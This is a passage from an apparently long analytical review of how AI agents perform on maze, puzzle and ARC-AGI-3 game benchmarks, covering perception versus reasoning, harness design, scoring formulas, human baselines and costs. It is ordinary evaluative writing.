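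Explaining the mechanisms made almost no difference, which seems to suggest that discovering them wasn't a problem. But the researchers tested the explanations only alongside the text description, and they don't report how many of the 15 mazes contained switches. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an explanation would help an agent that has only pictures.

### Standing on the switch

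For the main test, Guruprasad and colleagues chose the hardest of these conditions, pictures without the text description, to see whether agents could work out the effects of their actions by comparing pictures. They kept the instructions minimal and turned on extended thinking. The shortest solutions to the 50 new mazes ranged from about 20 actions to more than 80.

The three models solved only 6 of 150 episodes, four by Claude and one each by Kimi and Qwen. A watchdog program stopped 139 episodes because the agent had gone 30 steps without changing its position, its belongings or any mechanism. Average progress works out at about 0.17, so the agents typically ended much nearer the start than the halfway point that the paper describes.

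The models failed all 105 episodes in mazes with a switch. In 38 of them, the agent stood on a working switch and could have opened the gate with a single toggle. Yet the models flipped a switch only twice in the whole test, while they picked up 27 keys and opened 15 doors. Guruprasad and colleagues attribute this difference to discovery. The models had the same kind of pictures and the same actions for both mechanisms, and they could evidently see and act well enough to open some doors.

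Maze length doesn't explain it either. Across all the mazes, the length of the shortest solution predicted progress best, accounting for 17% of the variation. Among mazes solvable in 45 actions or fewer, it accounted for only 1%, and the number of gates accounted for 26%.

This is reasonable evidence that the models didn't discover what switches do, but perception could be part of the explanation. A circle on the floor may be harder to notice than a coloured key, especially once the agent is standing on it, and an agent may have crossed the switch on its way somewhere else without recognising it as an object. Guruprasad and colleagues acknowledge that the way they drew the switch could be responsible, and that one unfamiliar mechanism is too few for a firm conclusion. Running the same mazes with pictures only, plus a sentence explaining that switches open gates, would be a simple way to test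 this.

The agents were also bad at recovering when they got stuck. In Claude's failed episodes, 91% of the last 30 actions were attempts to walk forward into a wall. The watchdog inflates this figure somewhat, since any forward move during 30 steps without movement must be a collision, but Claude could have turned or tried something else. Claude also generated fewer reasoning tokens after a move that changed nothing (a median of 234) than after one that made progress (579). Kimi increasingly retraced its steps, and Qwen spent a growing share of its actions turning.

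Six solves in 150 episodes is a poor estimate of the best these models can do. In the earlier trials, they solved 60% of a different set of mazes when given a text description. The researchers never showed the models more than three previous pictures. They also didn't test people, so nobody knows how hard the mazes are for a person. All three models had newer versions by September 2026.

### Giving away the rules

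*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested those newer versions on puzzles where the agent must draw a path across a grid without knowing which paths are allowed. The agent receives the board as text, so it doesn't need to read a picture. It can work out the rules by submitting paths and seeing which cells break one.

The researchers then gave the models the rules. Claude Opus 5's score on the first five levels rose from 59.9 to 97.8, where about 100 means solving every level in as few actions as people who started without the rules. It solved all five levels in every one of 40 runs. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1. Opus 5's difficulty on these levels was therefore mostly in discovering the rules, while Qwen often couldn't solve them even with the rules.

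This helps explain why the explanations in MultiNet had so little effect. Explaining a rule helps only an agent that doesn't already know it and can use it. If an agent must read a maze correctly to succeed, and does so in only 10% of episodes, even a perfect explanation of the switches can't raise its success rate above 10%. An ablation measures what a component contributes with everything else unchanged, so the same component may matter far more once researchers have corrected another weakness.

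Two other projects found that discovery mattered. *OPINE-World* (2026) tested an agent in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games after removing the part that directed it towards interactions it had rarely tried. Performance fell most when the agent never discovered something it needed and kept rearranging familiar objects. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that withholding a game's rules could prevent a vision-language model from learning the game at all, even with training. Adding captions to the pictures helped in every game tested.

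### The same task in pictures and in words

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, 17 in all, including mazes, jigsaws, sliding blocks and a simulated robot arm. Gemini 3 Pro did best, succeeding in 46.6% of episodes at the easy setting and 26.0% at the hard one. The abstract on the ICLR website gives best scores of 26.8% and 12.6%, probably because it predates the addition of Gemini 3 Pro, which would mean that one new model nearly doubled the best score.

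The researchers redrew four of the tasks using typed characters, so that a model could solve them without processing an image. GPT-5 did much better on most of the typed versions, often with three or four times the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one, got worse on another and stayed about the same on two. The two open models did badly in both formats, so reading the picture can't have been their only problem. On a puzzle about moving matchsticks to correct an equation, every model did better with the picture, probably because the large digits made of typed characters were hard to read.

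Wang and colleagues also removed the messages that told a model when it had hit a wall or made an illegal move. Average performance fell for all four models tested. Like the MultiNet study, this one found that models struggle to work out the effect of an action from pictures alone.

The experiments agree less clearly about memory. In MultiNet, removing the three previous pictures cut the number of solves from 27 to 14. In VisGym, models did better with up to about four turns of history but worse with the full record. More pictures might therefore not have helped in MultiNet, although GPT-5 used a long history well in a task where it had to learn how far each command moved an object.

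To reduce the need for planning, the VisGym researchers showed models a picture of the finished puzzle at the start. This generally helped a lot, so working out what the solution looked like had been a large part of the difficulty. But on two tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse and often stopped too early. When shown the starting and finished pictures for these tasks, Gemini judged them identical in 80% of cases on one task and 57% on the other.

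Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, tested seeing and exploring separately. A model explores three connected rooms containing 12 objects, then answers questions such as where one object is in relation to another. In one version it sees pictures of the rooms, and in the other it reads descriptions of the same layouts, such as "chair is front-left and near". The model either chooses its own route or receives the observations of a simple scripted explorer. The table gives average scores, using the same script for pictures and text.

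| | Pictures, own route | Pictures, scripted route | Text, own route | Text, scripted route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 57.1% | 72.0% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.5% | 81.5% | 86.7% |

On the scripted route, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both scored 26 or 27 points lower with pictures than with text. When they chose their own route, GPT-5.2's score fell another 11 or 12 points, and Gemini's only three to five. In these results, using pictures lowered scores much more than exploration did, although the paper emphasises exploration as a primary bottleneck.

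People did better with pictures (96.4%) than with text (86.7%), although only three people took part, each in a few scenes. The pictures therefore contained enough information to answer the questions, but the models couldn't extract or use it.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the two models a correct map of the rooms, they answered about 95% of the questions correctly. The models had trouble building the map themselves, only partly because they misread the pictures. GPT-5.2 scored 72% for the positions of objects it had just seen, but only 42% for positions on its final map. It often replaced correct positions with wrong ones. Some of the drop may also come from converting positions relative to itself into positions on a shared map.

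The researchers then moved or turned four objects and sent the agents back to find the changes. GPT-5.2 kept the old direction for 69% of the turned objects when it was given pictures and 5.5% when it was given text. The researchers call this belief inertia. But GPT-5.2 could barely tell which way objects were facing when it first saw them, so it may have kept the old direction because it didn't see the change.

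### Reading correctly and reasoning badly

A model may read a picture of a problem correctly and still do worse than it would with text. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, gave models maths problems as ordinary text and as pictures of the same text. They also had each model transcribe the picture and then solve the problem from its own transcription. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5% of the problems from text, 70.9% from pictures and 76.4% from its transcriptions. It had read the problems well enough to solve them but reasoned less well when it worked directly from the image. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in MultiNet, scored 65.6% from pictures and 73.9% from text on a set of graduate-level science questions.

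A likely reason, according to *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), is that models given images wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped intermediate steps. Changing the font alone could also move accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. These effects could be larger or smaller in a maze, because a picture of a sentence is very different from a picture of a room. But some of the fall from 27 solves to 5 in MultiNet could have come from weaker reasoning about mazes that the models had read correctly.

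Having an agent describe the maze before it chooses an action would help test this. In a similar experiment with small grid puzzles in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o solved 8% of the puzzles directly and 20% when it first described the pictures and then reasoned from its own descriptions. The paper treats the improvement as evidence of a perception problem. But GPT-4o processed the pictures itself in both cases, so the result fits equally well with the model extracting more information from them than it uses when it answers directly.

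### Good plans and bad clicks

An agent that knows how to solve a puzzle may still be unable to carry out the solution. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein, 2026) introduces VLATIM, a five-part benchmark based on the 1990s puzzle game *The Incredible Machine 2*. Players of the game build chain reactions from objects such as bowling balls, seesaws and cats. In the benchmark, models have to recognise and locate objects, answer questions about their properties, explain or predict events, carry out simple tasks with the mouse, and finally solve whole puzzles. The table gives the scores out of 100 for the three middle parts.

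| Model | Properties | Cause and effect | Mouse tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.2 | 46.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.5 | 43.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.9 | 23.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 17.4 | 12.9 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 31.4 | 13.9 | 14.8 |

No model solved any of the six complete puzzles. Triebel and colleagues call Gemini and GPT-5 mini "Blind Strategists" because they made sensible plans but clicked in the wrong places. Both models gave positions only to the nearest 1% of the screen, and were sometimes much further off. The researchers call UI-TARS, a model trained to operate computer screens, and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, "Myopic Operators". These two usually clicked accurately but planned badly, and often failed to detect that they were stuck. UI-TARS sometimes destroyed a correct solution because it failed to detect that it had finished.

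Because both the models and the tasks differ, the contrast doesn't show that Gemini would have solved the puzzles with better aim. The researchers could test that by letting a model name an object and having software do the clicking, much as VisEscape's list of actions does. The sample was also tiny, the agents could take only ten actions per puzzle, and there was no human baseline. Triebel and colleagues chose small or older models and suggest testing newer ones and versions that reason at length. Current models would probably aim much better, given GPT-6 Astra's run through *Portal*.

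Models can still fail at planning when they don't have to discover the rules or aim their actions. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave open models path-drawing puzzles as text, explained all the rules and offered only legal moves. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16% of the puzzles, compared with 98% for people. It reached the end of the path in 85% of the puzzles, so most of its paths reached the end but broke at least one rule.

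Kaesberg and colleagues then let the models undo moves, which is of little use to a model that doesn't recognise its mistakes. GPT-OSS rarely undid a move and solved 5.8 percentage points fewer puzzles, while some of the weakest models gained one to three points.

### How much of the failure is perception?

The studies agree that vision-language models usually do worse when puzzles are presented as images instead of text. When Kaesberg and colleagues made this switch, the share of puzzles the models solved fell by 73%. MultiNet and Theory of Space also found large losses, as did VisGym for GPT-5. The direction of the effect is therefore well established for models up to about the generation of Claude Opus 4.8, at least in grids and simple simulated rooms.

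The results conflict on whether perception is the main problem for most models or only for some. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models to questions about images and videos. Perception caused 66% of the failures on images, and the causes of failure varied greatly by question type but hardly at all by model. In VisGym, by contrast, switching to text helped GPT-5 far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in VLATIM some models failed mainly at planning and others at locating things.

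The disagreement may be partly due to a difference in method. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Opus 5 read each wrong answer and assigned it a single main cause. An ablation removes a particular difficulty and tests whether the agent then succeeds. If an agent misreads a switch and also doesn't know what switches do, its failure would get one label, but fixing either problem alone wouldn't make it succeed. The ablation is the better guide for deciding what to improve.

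Newer models may also depend less on having the picture converted to text. When Ning and colleagues replaced their text boards with the raw 64-by-64 grid of pixels, several models did much worse, but Opus 5's score barely changed. Even with the text boards, the best of the 18 models they tested, Claude Fable 5, solved only 24% of the levels in a private set of games with new rules.

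## Games without instructions, scored against people: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best-known test of whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it on 25 March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored at least 97%. Much of this rise came from better models, and some came from changes in the software around them.

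### The games

ARC Prize set up a studio of game designers, who built 135 games by hand. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 of them are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to score commercial models and keeps the fully private ones for its prize competition.

Every game uses a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and may also be able to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line. The player has to discover both this rule and the aim, which is to cover all the yellow targets. On the third level, the player can move one of the mirror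 lines.

The designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable objects, so players can rely only on general ideas such as symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game works. Random play should win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, although the designers accepted easier opening levels. Random play wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

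### Pictures for people, numbers for models

The human testers saw a coloured board on a screen, but ARC Prize's own tests give models each board only as text, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains. ARC Prize can therefore test models that don't accept images. Han and colleagues describe the text as rows of numbers, one for the colour of each cell, and estimate that a full board takes about 4,000 tokens.

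This fit the designers' aim of making reasoning, not perception, the difficult part. It also means the official scores are evidence about how well models discover rules and plan, but not about their vision, because a model could score 100% without being able to read a picture.

### The scoring formula

ARC Prize calls its measure relative human action efficiency. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model took to complete it, the score for the level is

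*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

and a level the model doesn't complete scores 0. Squaring the ratio makes wasted actions expensive. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. (The formula printed in the paper applies the square after the cap, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

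Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, of which the model completes the first *k*, the game score is

*E* = min((1 + 2 + … + *k*)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1*S*₁ + 2*S*₂ + … + *nS*ₙ)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*))

and the final score is the average over all games. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

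A model can score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means it was at least as efficient as the baseline on all of them. In a five-level game, if a model takes twice the baseline on level 2 but beats the baseline by 7% or more on the other four levels, its average is above 100%, and the formula caps it at 100%. Because of this cap, a model that is slightly more efficient than people gets the same score as one that needs half as many actions.

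Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time before each move. ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times the baseline number of actions on any level, mainly to save money. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on level 2 also cannot play the later levels, which are worth the most. When Han and colleagues allowed more actions and more time, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 52%.

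### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize had 486 members of the public make 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed every level on their first attempt. It bases its statement that people can solve 100% of the games on this rule, but a typical person can't solve nearly that many.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts for each public game. Across these games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 12 who tried sp80 did. OpenAI used the logs of these games to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

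The human baseline sets a higher standard because it leaves out people who failed. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If an even number of players did, it uses the slower of the middle two. Only two people completed the last level of sp80, so the baseline there is the number of actions the slower one took.

Scoring was stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best player on each level and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April because one unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score. It estimated that the changes raised scores for people and models by about half a percentage point. The April version of the paper and the later results use the median.

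On the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. The criticism is partly right. In the figure for people, a game counts as solved if any two of its testers solved it, while the models' figure is an average that also penalises wasted actions. A fairer comparison in March would have been about 48% for people against less than 1% for AI, which is still a very large gap.

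The average tester is also a more useful comparison for later models. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games in July, which seemed far below human performance but was already close to the average person's score.

Two other conditions limit the comparison. ARC Prize paid testers $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using few actions. It also stopped them after 30 minutes, although the median failed attempt lasted only about six minutes. Some people might have finished more games, or used fewer actions, with a different incentive.

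### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives scores on the semi-private games, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard harness carries forward only what the model writes in its replies, while the Provider Adapter harness also uses the model developer's memory features.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
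| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not given |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not given |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not given |

Even the scores with the standard harness aren't fully comparable. When Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, ARC Prize changed the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so it kept their existing scores. The new wording may have helped later models a little, but it's unlikely to explain much of a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

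Some smaller and cheaper models still score close to zero, although Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 35% in September. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Both do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the earlier versions of the benchmark, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61% on ARC-AGI-2.

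The contrast is even sharper between Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 82% and 84% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scored 2.6% and Sonnet 72.4%. Skill at inferring a rule from given examples evidently doesn't guarantee skill at finding one by experiment. However, the list of results doesn't include the harness used for either score, and a difference in harness could account for much of the gap.

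### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings. The resulting report, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, describes three kinds of failure.

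Most often, a model identified what an action did but not its purpose in the game. In the game cd82, Opus had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another key poured paint, but it never turned the container to face the right way and then poured.

Models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as *Breakout*, in which a ball knocks out bricks, when the task was to find the right combination of key properties. The resemblance was superficial, and the mistake led to many wasted actions.

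A model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

ARC Prize concluded that the two models failed in different ways. Opus settled on a theory quickly and kept it even when it was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 thought of more theories, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In one game with a mirror, GPT-5.5 identified the reflection and then considered *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi.

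These examples convincingly describe what happened, but ARC Prize doesn't report how often each of the three kinds of failure occurred. GPT-5.5's normal reasoning wasn't visible, so ARC Prize had to run the model in a special mode that made it explain itself. Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the harness, because a model that can't see why it rejected *Tetris* ten moves ago is likely to consider it again.

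### Losing the reasoning between moves

OpenAI made this argument in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its models reason privately before they reply, and the standard harness discarded that reasoning after every action. Sol's context still contained its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans or conclusions behind them, so it spent a long time working out the game again before each move.

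The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At about 4,000 characters per board, roughly 40 boards fit within that limit. One action can return up to seven boards if it sets off an animation, so in some games the model could no longer see what it had done six or seven moves earlier.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning in the conversation and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reports scores only with neither change or with both, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

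OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he distinguished harnesses built for the benchmark, which he wouldn't accept, from general settings that any customer can use. He thought using different settings for different companies might make comparisons uneven, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs.

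### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives its score on the semi-private games and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
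| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result with the standard harness. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, it also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the Provider Adapter.

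The bottom row suggests that preserving the private reasoning is only part of the explanation. If "none" means that Astra does no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had nothing to preserve, yet the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from compaction, which kept a summary of the early moves that the standard harness would have lost.

It's also odd that, with the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Without private reasoning, it may have done its thinking in its replies, which the standard harness carries forward. With low effort, it would have done some of that thinking privately and lost it. The high cost of the run with no effort fits this explanation, but ARC Prize hasn't tested it.

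ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance. The widely reported 99.9% is the best of six runs. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, and the published version gave 99.99%. The choice of which run to report makes little difference here because all six scores are high.

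The choice of harness makes a big difference, especially when comparing models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. That is still about eight times Sol's score, so Astra was a large improvement whichever harness ARC Prize used.

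ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and leaves the model to choose what to write down. It is the better basis for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model plays when it can use the memory features its developer built, which is closer to how customers use the model.

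The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers remembered why they had made their previous moves and did not have to start thinking again from a written record after each key press. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. But every agent's score belongs to an assembled system, and the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can turn on and contains no information about the games.

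### Adding the parts one at a time

Han and colleagues at MIT used a harness called VISTA, which sends the model pictures. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, adding one feature at a time.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, boards as text | 13.33 |
| Boards as pictures | 47.32 |
| More actions and time allowed | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
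| Two files for notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 |
| Tool for looking up and enlarging any earlier picture | 94.10 |
| Tool for reading exact colours | 99.00 |

The jump from 13 to 47 is probably weak evidence that Sol understands pictures better than text. The score of 13 came from OpenAI's programming interface and all the others from its Codex app, so more than the format changed. Pictures also leave more room for the game's history, because each takes about 308 tokens and the text version takes about 4,000. When Han and colleagues ran the complete harness with text instead of pictures, Sol scored about the same but used more than twice as many tokens.

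The largest later gain, from 70 to 94, came from letting Sol look back. In one game, after the board reset, Sol retrieved four pictures from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map. In another, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple mark.

The score of 94 is the best evidence here about vision because Sol was working from pictures alone at that stage. It shows that a mid-2026 model can read these boards well enough to play, whereas the slightly older models in MultiNet mostly failed without a text description. But the boards are simple, and when Han and colleagues drew the same games in three dimensions, Sol's score fell from 99 to 84 and it needed 20,640 actions instead of 9,126. The same harness scored only 63% on 39 questions about tracing mazes and tangled lines in a single picture, compared with 92% for people.

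With Claude Opus 5, VISTA scored 100 and used 57% fewer actions than the human baseline. The prompt included an instruction to use as few actions as possible, while the only instruction in ARC Prize's prompt is to win, so part of this advantage may come from the difference in instructions.

These results undermine one of ARC Prize's early arguments against harnesses. Before the launch, ARC Prize found that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, tr87, but left it at 0% on another, bp35. It concluded that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. With VISTA, which uses the same short prompt for every game, Opus 5 finished both tr87 and bp35 in fewer actions than the human baseline. A general harness can help with many games if the model is good enough.

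However, all of VISTA's scores come from public games, and both models were released after the games, so Han and colleagues can't rule out that the games were in the training data. Memorised solutions would presumably have helped in the official harness too, where Sol scored only 13, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

The hidden games may also be harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy states the opposite. The July scores fit the paper better. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 5 scored 40.7% and 30.2%.

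### Shorthand and short routes

With the standard harness, a model's notes are its main memory. Astra's were unusually compact, written in a shorthand it invented for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured bars, one plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes recorded where to click for each operation, or the turn number and the character's position, direction and load.

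ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but none as precise. GPT-5.5 often identified the right facts without turning them into a plan, while Astra's notes contain both the state of the game and the exact order of the next moves. The shorthand may have helped Astra play better, but the notes alone can't show this, because a model that understands a game can also describe it more briefly.

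In the run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. It now thinks the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play it about as efficiently as people.

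ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then wrote others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against the board. ARC Prize treats these runs as a test of Astra and its tools together, because the human testers could not write programs or take notes.

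### What a game costs

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Its best run with the standard harness cost about $475 per game. All of Astra's runs exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

The human testers received at least $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games. ARC Prize calculates this as $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished. Since people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, the pay per finished game was about $35 ($12.78 ÷ 0.42 + $5). Astra finished nearly every game in its best run, so its cost per finished game was roughly ten times the human figure. The comparison is rough because the games were different and the pay doesn't include the cost of running the test centre.

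The cost of running Astra with the Provider Adapter fell from $23,457 at no effort to $17,332 at maximum effort, probably because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. Higher effort may therefore be the cheapest way to run a model on a long game.

### What ARC Prize concludes

In the paper, ARC Prize said that a system would beat the benchmark if it matched human action efficiency on private games it had never seen. It now accepts that Astra has done so. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and Knoop said there was no evidence yet to call it one. At the launch, OpenAI's president had said he personally believed that it was one.

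ARC Prize is cautious mainly because the games are narrow. They share one format, their rules never involve chance, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize had also said at the benchmark's launch, before Astra succeeded, that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. In April, though, it presented its human data as proof that such intelligence didn't exist yet, and Astra closed the gap with humans five months later.

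Another reason for caution is that companies may have trained their models for this kind of game. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have had people label examples of good play in similar games, although there is no direct evidence that it did. On Witness, the private set of path-drawing and other puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. If its skill at ARC-AGI-3 were completely general, one might expect a clear lead there too.

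Outsiders can't easily settle this because, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only from the public set and gives just a total for the hidden ones. ARC Prize's agreements with the companies it tests forbid them to keep the semi-private games, but it acknowledges that some may leak over time. Running Astra on the 55 fully private games would be a stronger test, if ARC Prize could do it without sending the games to OpenAI.

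## What puzzle success says about general reasoning

GPT-6 Astra worked out dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than successful human players typically needed, so it plainly reasons well about games of that kind. The claim that such a model reasons well in general goes further and depends on three premises:

1. The puzzle is new to the model.
2. Solving it takes inference, and recall or brute-force search would not be enough.
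3. The ability that solves the puzzle also serves other tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 supports the first two premises better than the escape rooms or the recorded demonstrations do. The evidence for the third is thin.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the first ARC puzzles, makes the best-known case for inferring general ability from puzzles. Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and probably could have learned many other things. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers or from millions of practice games. Chollet argued that developers can produce almost any skill this way, given enough built-in knowledge or training data.

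Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. ARC-AGI-3 uses new games and counts actions for this reason. Each action gives the player a little more experience of the game, and a player who quickly understands the rules needs fewer actions.

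*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. It does accept that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, which is enough for the argument from puzzles.

More seriously, the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out much of what Chollet's definition includes. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on tests that require no more than a human-sized amount of practice. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions within a game but not the training that came before it. Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, but it may have trained on far more games than any of the human testers had played. Its score is good evidence that it now learns such games efficiently, but the amount of experience it needed to reach that point, which also matters under Chollet's definition, is unknown.

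### How new the puzzles are

A puzzle can be new in its details, its rules or its whole format. Chollet distinguishes local generalisation, handling new examples of a known task, from broad generalisation, handling situations the developers did not foresee across a wide category of tasks. EscapeCraft's generated rooms mostly test the local kind, since each new layout uses the same keys, notes and locks. *Portal* may not test even local generalisation, because walkthroughs are available online. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games demand more, because each has its own rules.

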